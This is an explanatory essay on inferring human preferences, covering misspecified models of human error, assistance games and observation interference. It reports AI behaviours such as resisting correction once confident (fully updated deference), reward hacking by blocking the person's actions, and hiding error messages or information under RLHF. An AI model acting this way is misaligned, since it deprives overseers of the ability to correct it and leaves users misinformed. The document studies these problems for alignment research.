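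Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of Dana predicts that she will play until two on five nights a week. To do better than she does, an assistant must know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, and more accurate predictions do not help it tell them apart. A simple model of error may be adequate for driving, where people are fairly good at getting what they want, but Christiano doubts that it would be adequate for designing a city. Christiano also does not expect a full account of human error to be any easier to write than a full account of human behaviour.

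Steinhardt and Evans show what can happen when a learner has the wrong model of human error. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious, and the learner tries to infer how much she values having the paper done. It assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all, so after watching Alice put it off for six days, the learner is very confident that she doesn't value the finished paper enough to justify the work. On the last day she writes it. The learner now attributes her behaviour to a lot of noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

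Checking a learner's predictions may not expose such an error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers this person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. It could easily predict more accurately than a learner that identifies the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it.

### How far small errors spoil the inferred reward

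Every practical learner uses an imperfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. A model is misspecified when it differs from the way people actually choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a misspecified model still implies a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

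Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the learner's assumptions are wrong. At a distance of 0, the two functions rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. A wrong value of β in the Boltzmann model leaves the distance at 0, since it only rescales the rewards. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or how actions change the world, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

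Potential shaping, which adds a bonus (the potential) for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, explains the problem with discounting. The potentials cancel exactly only at the discount factor used to build them. Suppose the learner uses 0.99 and Dana's true factor is 0.98. A potential of 500 on being in bed then leaves a remainder of 0.01 × 500 = 5 at every step she spends there. Nothing limits the size of the potential, so a smaller error in the discount factor can leave the same remainder if the potential is larger. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions in advance might help, provided the true reward function is not among them.

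Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to arbitrary small changes in the observed policy. For example, someone who barely favours one of two options picks each about half the time, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Their measure counts this reversal as the largest possible error because it ignores how strongly the person cares. For an assistant, though, misranking two films that Dana likes almost equally is a much smaller failure than misranking sleep and insomnia. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

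Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too found a bad worst case, in which a person's behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model and the inferred reward is still badly wrong. But to construct it they had to bias the person at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe. For less contrived cases they proved a bound:

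$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here *θ*\* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and *θ̃* for the learner's estimate of them. *D* is the average gap between the person's actual behaviour and the model's predictions, and *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward numbers move away from the best ones. Halving *D* therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that break this condition, but argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

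Their experiments fit the hopeful view. In one, ten people played the game Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft towards a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's location from their steering. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the learner's model, its estimates improved steadily, without sudden failures.

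Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. The two sets of results are compatible. In Lunar Lander the learner had to find one number, and the researchers knew the right answer. When the range of possible reward functions is that narrow, small errors in the model can lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's negative results allow a far wider range, which is closer to the situation of an assistant that knows little about what Dana values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method tolerates mistaken demonstrators, but only if some reward function close to the true one would explain their behaviour, a condition Dana's late nights may not meet.

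A wrong model of someone's irrationality can also do more harm than the irrationality itself. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and gave the learner either the correct model of the bias or the Boltzmann model. Whether the model was correct affected what the learner inferred far more than which bias the people had. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much.

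### Adding normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that learning what people want is not hopeless but requires what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observing the person cannot supply them. People must rely on such assumptions too, because the theorem also applies to human observers. For example, Dana's flatmates may all agree that she stays up too late, though they have seen only what the assistant has seen.

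Even a modest assumption about how agents plan can make it possible to infer their preferences from behaviour. In a study by Owain Evans and colleagues, simulated agents walk around a small town with doughnut shops, noodle shops and vegetarian cafés. Some cannot resist a doughnut shop once they are near it, and some do not know which places are open. The learner recovered their preferences fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it considered only six planners, none of which deliberately acted against its own preferences. By leaving out such planners, the researchers had made the assumption that the theorem requires.

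*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, applying David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot imply what ought to be. It argues that even treating human values as a utility function is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. Mindermann and Armstrong also invoke Hume, but their problem is only loosely parallel to his. Whether Dana wants early nights may be a fact about her mind, and if so, psychology or neuroscience might supply the missing assumption.

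An example from Armstrong suggests that inspecting an agent's internal workings may not be enough to tell what it wants. A simple agent presses button 0 until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses button 1 instead. Pressing the switch again sends it back to button 0. An observer can read the agent's entire program, which does nothing else. The switch might be like brain surgery forced on an agent that wants to press 0, it might be like freeing an agent that always wanted to press 1 from a tiresome obligation, or it might change which button the agent enjoys. The program is consistent with all three interpretations. A human brain has much more structure, and a desire that someone always suppresses could leave traces in it without affecting behaviour. But a scientist would need a theory of what wanting looks like in a brain to recognise those traces as a desire.

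This reply is consistent with the theorem because it makes an assumption about people. The theorem requires some assumption, but not necessarily a strong one. Assuming that people are seldom at their worst commits a designer to much less than assuming that they value a benefit tomorrow half as much as the same benefit today, and it is much less likely to be wrong.

### Learning biases from data

If engineers cannot list every human bias, perhaps a neural network could learn the planner along with the reward function. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations.

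Shah and colleagues added assumptions to get around the theorem. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid. This was not enough, because a person who always seeks a reward is still indistinguishable from one who always avoids its opposite. So in one version they also told the learner the true rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In another they withheld all the rewards, but first trained the network to plan perfectly and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour, which kept it close to rational. They scored each method by how much of the maximum true reward an agent would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

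| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| The person plans the same way everywhere, and most of the rewards are known | 90% |
| The person plans the same way everywhere and is close to rational | 86% |
| The person plans the same way everywhere | 3% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour best, getting 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves right on new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started close to rational. But the reward functions it learned were almost useless. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that without further assumptions "you basically just get nonsense".

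The theorem still applies when a system learns people's biases. Instead of assuming specific biases, the system assumes more loosely that people are nearly rational, or that someone already knows what they want in some cases. This flexibility also reduced performance when the simulated person was perfectly rational. The learned planners achieved about 87% of the maximum, compared with 98% for a learner with an exact planner.

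*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studied language-model agents that were supposed to act on particular preferences. A statistical model that estimated both the agents' preferences and their decision errors predicted new choices better than models that estimated only one of the two, and better than a model that assumed the agents acted perfectly on the intended preferences. Both adjustments are therefore useful for prediction, but whether a given departure from the intended preferences counts as a mistake or a different preference still depends on how the model separates the two.

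### Using approval as a second channel

People often disapprove of what they do. If Dana says at breakfast that she should have gone to bed, the assistant has a second source of evidence, and some of her biases may affect her actions but not her approval. One proposal is to compare what she does with what she approves of, and to treat whatever is the same in both as more likely to be a preference and whatever differs as more likely to be a bias.

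The theorem still applies, because saying something is also behaviour. Dana's full policy includes every answer she would give to every question, and a planner can account for those answers too. In the example of her conflicting choices, stopping the game looked worth 1 at breakfast and −1 at eleven. These judgements differ by 2, but we can't tell from that which is distorted. The true value is 1 if she is right at breakfast, −1 if she is right at eleven, and 6 − 4 = 2 if she is wrong both times because each judgement discounts the future.

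An assistant that gives more weight to a person's approval than to their actions is making a normative assumption. This assumption is plausible for temptation, since people tend to be more patient in what they endorse than in what they do. It is less plausible when people want to look good, because someone may approve of a worthy documentary but actually prefer the comedy. Observing both approval and actions still reduces how much a designer has to assume, because a bias that affects only one of them produces a disagreement the designer can see.

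### Settling for narrow tasks

Many useful systems don't need a complete account of what someone wants. A car that learns to park from a skilled driver can rely on the assumption that the driver is nearly rational. That assumption is close to true for parking, and anyone can check whether the car parks well.

The theorem doesn't apply to a system that only copies people, because copying doesn't require splitting a policy into wants and mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they say that for imitation it doesn't matter whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones, as long as they help the system to copy. But the copy also repeats the person's mistakes. An assistant could safely learn Dana's preferred bedroom brightness by imitation, but if it learned her bedtime that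 way, it would keep her up until two.

### Relying on what language models know about mistakes

Language models are trained on a large amount of text in which people discuss one another's mistakes. If people share normative assumptions, a model may have learned them from this text, and engineers could then use its judgement without writing the assumptions down.

One version of this is the method that Horter and colleagues use to lower β for human judgements that look biased. If a language model puts the probability of a bias at *D*, they set

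$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where *θ* is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply β falls once *D* passes it. Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They simulated annotators who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β preferred the correct answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

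The method depends on normative assumptions at several points. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences behind the biased ones. The test questions came with answers labelled as correct or least biased. For some types of bias, the language model systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the sign of the model's judgements. This was a practical instance of the theorem's missing minus sign, and people supplied the information needed to correct it.

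The learner's conclusion about Dana depends heavily on how a language model judges her choices. If the model marks her five late nights as biased, β falls towards 0 for those nights, leaving mainly the two early nights as evidence, and the learner infers that she prefers sleep. If the model instead attributes her early nights only to guilt, the learner infers that she prefers the game. We can use probability theory to identify the wrong answer in the bank teller problem, but we have no comparable standard for deciding which of Dana's choices are mistakes.

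There is also evidence that training language models to be helpful changes how they predict human behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained on human preferences, on more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base models predicted people's decisions better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the trained models did. The trained models did better on one-shot textbook games and simple lotteries, where people behave more as theory recommends. They were worse at predicting how people reciprocate and retaliate in longer games. A judge with the same bias could mistake retaliation for an error when the person wanted to punish unfairness.

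The theorem therefore applies to language models too. The text a model learned from is more human behaviour, and someone has to decide that what people write about mistakes is a good guide to what mistakes are. A language model is still a far richer source of normative assumptions than a formula with one parameter. It could give Dana's assistant a list of common reasons for staying up late, but the assistant would probably have to ask Dana which of them fits her.

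## Why an uncertain AI gains from clarifying what people want

An assistant cannot learn which of Dana's late nights are mistakes just by watching her, but it can ask her. Questions take up her time, though, and an AI system will ask them only if its goal gives it a reason to. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a goal, in a model that researchers now usually call an assistance game.

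### Two players and one reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with two problems with having a robot infer a reward function from watching people and then act on it. A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will end up trying to get coffee for itself. The designer can fix this by giving the robot a permanent goal of getting the person what they want. The second problem is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do.

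In an assistance game, a human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward. At each step that reward is *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the AI, and *θ* stands for what the human wants. The human knows *θ* from the start. The AI has only a prior probability for each possible *θ*, which it updates as it sees what the human does. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total

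$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where γ is the discount factor. Neither player gets a bonus for teaching or learning. Both activities pay only because a better-informed AI earns more of the reward that the two players share.

In the paper's smallest example, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that this person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

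In this game's solution, the person makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the model's original name to this incentive to behave informatively.

### The argument for asking

The case for asking people what they want, and for asking well, rests on five premises.

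1. The AI's reward depends on whether the person gets what the person wants.
2. The AI is unsure what that is.
3. The person's responses carry information about it.
4. Clearer information gains more than it costs.
5. The AI can affect how the person responds, for example by choosing what to ask and how to show the options.

If the first four hold, an AI that asks before acting has a higher expected reward than one that guesses. If the fifth also holds, the AI gains from improving the question, because a person who can answer more clearly gives it better information. The designer doesn't need a separate rule requiring the AI to consult people.

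Suppose Dana's assistant can set up either a warning before her last match (option A) or a hard stop at eleven (option B). Based on her past behavior, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting A and 0.4 to her wanting B. A right choice is worth 10 and a wrong one −5. If the assistant acts now, it sets up the warning, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

The assistant could ask first. Suppose a pop-up in the middle of a match gets the right answer 70% of the time, whichever option she wants. Following that answer is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. A calmer question with a preview of both options might get the right answer 90% of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. The better interface is therefore worth 3 more than the pop-up, and the assistant should be willing to give up as much as 3 in value to use it.

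Decision theorists call this kind of gain the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before deciding. Compared with acting now, the pop-up's answer is worth 1.5 and the better interface's answer is worth 4.5. If any interruption makes Dana worse off by 2, only the better interface is worth showing.

An answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. If answers were right 60% of the time or less, they would be useless here, because even after Dana said "hard stop" the assistant would think she was at least as likely to want the warning. At 70%, the same answer raises the probability that she wants the hard stop from 0.4 to about 0.61, which is enough to change the decision.

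### Teaching and asking in solved games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether people have an incentive to teach a robot by simulating people who steered it around a grid before it took over. A simulated expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot had lower regret after watching the teacher, even though its ordinary learning algorithm assumed it was watching an expert. This shows that teaching would help, but because the people were simulated, it doesn't show that real people teach this way.

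*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. In the solutions, the human chooses actions partly to signal the recipe, and the robot interprets them that way. This robot learns faster than one that assumes the human is cooking alone.

Asking can emerge in the same way. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of neural networks in small grid worlds. Both networks gained a point for each object of the right kind they collected and lost one for each of the wrong kind. One network, the principal, was always told which kind was right. In one experiment the assistant network also received this information in half the games, but the principal's input did not show whether the assistant had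 it. The principal lost a little reward when it moved, and each network observed only nearby squares.

The networks had no language, but after training, an assistant that was uncertain about what to collect moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues had not rewarded the assistant for asking, but they interpret its move as a question and the principal's last step, or its absence, as the answer.

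Ten people then took the principal's place in a fruit-collecting game. They scored 4.2 on average with an assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, people and assistants did about as well as pairs of networks that had trained together. The assistants could cooperate with people but sometimes misread them because they had learned to interpret another network's movements.

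Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) compared assistance with the usual method of learning a reward function and then maximising it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, summarise that result as showing that assistance can satisfy people's preferences better. One reason is that learning and acting can overlap in an assistance game. Dana's assistant could start with work that is useful under either option, such as finding out when her morning classes begin, and ask its question only when the next step depends on her answer.

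### People who do not yet know what they like

The human in a standard assistance game knows *θ* exactly, but Dana may not know whether she would like a hard stop until she has tried one for a week. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies whether an AI can help someone who is still learning what they want.

A multi-armed bandit is like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person names a machine in each round, and the AI plays either that machine or another. Only the person sees the payout, so the AI has to learn about the machines from the person's choices while the person is still learning about them too.

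Chan and colleagues proved that, under a fairly weak condition, some AI policy will lead the pair to settle on the best machine eventually. The condition is that the person names the machine with the best average so far more often than any other. The AI mostly plays the machine the person has named most often, but it also tries every machine now and then, less and less often over time. This gives the person experience they might never have sought.

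An AI that assumes people already know their tastes can do lasting harm. Suppose Dana tries a hard stop once, on a bad night, and goes back to having no limit. An assistant that always repeats her most frequent request will not suggest the hard stop again, so she never learns that she would have come to like it. Chan and colleagues proved that a person and an assistant like this can stay with the worse option forever.

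They also trained AIs to help simulated learners over 50 rounds with four machines. One learner usually named the machine with the best record. It gained about 2.1 payouts from an AI that had the right model of how it learned, and lost almost 4 with an AI that assumed the learner already knew what it liked. In another version, the AI chose each round whether to play a machine itself or let the learner play. The AI first tried the machines on the learner's behalf, then watched what the learner chose, and spent the last rounds playing the machine that seemed best.

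A learner who is easy to interpret can be easier to help than one who chooses well. Consider a learner who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. Alone, this learner wastes a fixed share of rounds, because even the best machine sometimes loses. But each choice shows the AI exactly how the last round went, so the AI can play as well as if it saw the payouts itself. With help, this learner's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. None of these learners was a real person, which Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation.

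### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are hard to solve because the AI has to plan for everything it might come to believe after each possible action. Most earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The assistant can move around and place or break blocks. Both players gain a point when either player's action brings the house closer to the blueprint, and lose a point when it takes the house further from it.

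PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses both to compare possible actions.

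Training the assistant also required simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and tried eight ways of modelling how people behave. The assistants performed best when trained with models that combined imitating the recorded people with planning ahead, and worst when trained with models that treated people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

One experiment compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models, first to predict what a person would do next and then to imitate an expert helper. All worked with the same simulated person, who finished about 90% of the house in every case.

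| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Trained to predict the person | 240 | 2% |
| Trained to predict, then to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

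This is good evidence that an AI can act usefully while unsure of a complicated goal, and can learn from corrections. It is weaker evidence about asking questions, because the assistant could not ask them in words. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, since people would find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, on its own.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since given the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for games that a human and an AI play many times. In the long run, the two earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In their setting, the AI sees the reward after each round, which real assistants often cannot do. The human's preferences may change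 over time, but not in response to what the AI does.

### Why training on single replies gives little reason to ask

Ordinary RLHF can instead reward a language model for guessing. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, raters compare conversations that differ only in the model's last message. Suppose Dana writes "Help me get to bed earlier" and the model can either guess which option she wants or ask her. With the numbers above, a guess is worth 4 immediately, while a good question is worth 8.5, but only after she replies. If raters score only what the first message achieves, the guess gets 4 and the question gets 0. The question would score higher if they rated the whole conversation.

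A rater who imagines the rest of the conversation might still prefer a clarifying question, so the AI may still have a weak incentive to ask. Some versions of RLHF also take several turns into account, which removes part of the problem.

Another part of the problem remains because the model's reward still comes from a rater's opinion. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a model can earn high ratings by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, fooling the rater does not increase the reward, which depends on what the person actually wants. They propose training language models in such games. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then gain by asking questions when it had to work out a complicated task over several turns.

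They have not yet tried this, and some researchers doubt that the approach will spread. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan, who led the bandit paper, says he thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models. He notes that by 2022 the field had settled on a much cruder method, in which no human acts alongside the AI and people's uncertainty about their own preferences is not explicitly modeled. AssistanceZero partly answers the worry about difficulty, but only in a game where a program can check every block against the blueprint.

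### Premise 1: whether the AI has the right goal

The argument uses a mathematical model that assumes the AI's reward depends on what the person wants. In practice, engineers train a neural network on a reward signal, and the network may come to pursue something else. Chan recalls that researchers did not understand this possibility well when they were developing assistance games. The theorems about these games do not rule it out, because they assume the AI's goal.

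The reward signal may also be wrong. When PPO failed in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

An AI with the wrong goal might still ask questions, just as a con artist takes an interest in what people want. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning what people want the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn it for its own ends. Thoughtful questions from Dana's assistant are therefore only weak evidence that it shares her goal.

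### Premise 2: certainty and fully updated deference

As the AI learns, it becomes less uncertain and gains less from asking. Once the assistant is 99% sure that Dana wants the warning, acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 9.85. Perfect information would add only 0.15. A question that gets the right answer 90% of the time would add nothing, because even if Dana replied "hard stop", the assistant would think there was only about an 8% chance that she wanted one and would still choose the warning.

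This does no harm if the assistant is right. But suppose it is wrong, and Dana does want the hard stop. She says so, and the assistant keeps sending warnings. If it treats each of her answers as separate evidence, three such answers raise the probability that she wants the hard stop to about 88%, and it switches to the hard stop. But it might explain her first answer as guilt after a late night. It would then expect the same guilt to produce the same answer next time, so it would learn almost nothing when she repeated it.

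The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a general version of this problem against the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which advocates assistance games. Supporters of assistance games had hoped that an AI unsure of its goal would let people correct it or switch it off, because they know something about the goal that it does not. MIRI's objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, is that the AI would do better to learn what it can from people and then act on its own conclusions. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

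*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure what that colour is, it has a reason to ask about it, but it has no reason to ask whether anybody wants the paperclips.

One reply is that nobody should want an AI to defer forever. Any good learner will eventually conclude that it understands what people want, and if it is right, its independence does them little harm. The danger comes from learners that are confident and wrong. Designers can make these less likely by building the AI to assign some probability to a wide range of goals, including that people want no paperclips at all, and some to its model of human error being mistaken.

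Critics answer that this makes everything depend on the AI learning the right values, when they wanted deference as a safeguard in case it learned the wrong ones. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem supports them here, since watching Dana for longer may never correct the AI's wrong model of her mistakes. An AI that is unsure still has reason to ask, but its uncertainty about the goal cannot guarantee that people will be able to correct it later.

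### Premise 3: whether responses carry information

How much an AI learns from a response depends on how it interprets the response. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that an AI can become impossible to correct long before it is 99% sure of what a person wants. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it to go equally well at the side or on top.

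Suppose the robot uses standard inverse reinforcement learning and assumes that the person chooses almost perfectly. It expects the person to place a block at the side every time if they want the first shape, and half the time if they want the second. Seeing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the second, it still considers the second more likely and completes it. A block on top would make it even more confident in the second shape, so a person who wants the first has no move that prevents the wrong result.

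Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose to fix this with a robot that expects the person to be communicating. Someone who wanted the second shape, and knew how the robot would interpret each block, would put the next one on top to remove any doubt, so a block at the side is now a clear sign of the first shape. In the class of games they study, this lets the person convey any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misinterpret people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, which leaves them with more control.

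Sometimes nobody is available to respond to an AI, such as when an assistant sorts Dana's messages while she sleeps or controls thousands of devices that no person supervises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when an AI will get no more information, its best policy is to maximise the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it considers possible. Being unsure then gives it no reason to wait. For example, if the robot in the paperclip game thinks that *θ* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and ⅓, it acts exactly as it would if it knew that *θ* was ⅙. It is cautious only if a mistake would be bad enough under some of the reward functions it considers possible to affect the average.

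### Premise 4: whether an answer is worth its cost

A very capable AI may be able to predict Dana's answer from her messages and past choices. If it already knows what she would say, asking her adds no information and isn't worth even a one-second interruption. An AI that asks only to gain information would then have no reason to let Dana make the decision.

Dana might want to decide for herself, even if the assistant would have chosen the same option. Being consulted is then part of what she wants, and an AI that shares her goal should take that into account. But it can do so only if the designer included this preference among the possible values of *θ*. A reward function that scores only when Dana goes to bed leaves it out.

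### Premise 5: how the AI affects responses

The AI has a reason to build a better interface because it can influence how people respond. But it could also use that influence in ways other than asking clearer questions. An assistant might learn more from Dana's choices by hiding information from her, or earn more reward by steering her towards a preference that is easier to satisfy. The argument so far doesn't show that the AI would prefer clearer questions to these methods.

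## When a helpful AI hides information to learn preferences

An assistant that shares Dana's goal can still have a reason to hide information from her. A standard theorem shows that free information never makes the best available decision worse for someone deciding alone, because they can ignore what they don't need. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an AI who act together when neither sees everything, and identifies three situations in which the best assistant hides information for the person's benefit.

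In most earlier work on assistance games, both players saw the whole state of the world, and only the human's preferences were private. Here each player may see only part of it, and what one player does can change what the other sees.

### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another action would have changed the world in the same way, earned the same immediate reward, and given the person a strictly more informative observation. Requiring the same change and reward excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between informing someone and doing something else useful. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world. For example, a full price list is more informative than a copy with half the prices blacked out, because anyone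 can make the copy from the full list but nobody can recover the full list from the copy.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for what it hides. She will be less certain, but her beliefs will still be calibrated, so that things she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Real users seldom know an assistant's policy, and hiding the same information could easily mislead them.

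If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, it never needs to interfere with what the person sees. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets ½ on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. RLHF can instead reward a system for hiding error messages, because hiding them may get it better feedback. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, also traces deceptive behaviour under RLHF to people seeing only part of what happened.

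The proof for the general case starts with an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides information. It then replaces each interfering action with the more informative one. The person knows everything the assistant saw, so she can work out what it would have hidden, ignore that part and act as before. The new pair earns just as much reward without any interference.

### Passing on what only the assistant knows

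This proof fails if the assistant uses knowledge the person lacks to decide what to hide. Suppose a user wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics processors. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The user sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from her list. The reward is 1 if she installs an available, compatible version and 0 otherwise.

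If five versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks from the full list will be right 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, she will be right every time, even if she takes the list at face value. The assistant has 1,024 ways to edit the list, and all of them except leaving it unchanged count as interference. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal assistant in this game interferes.

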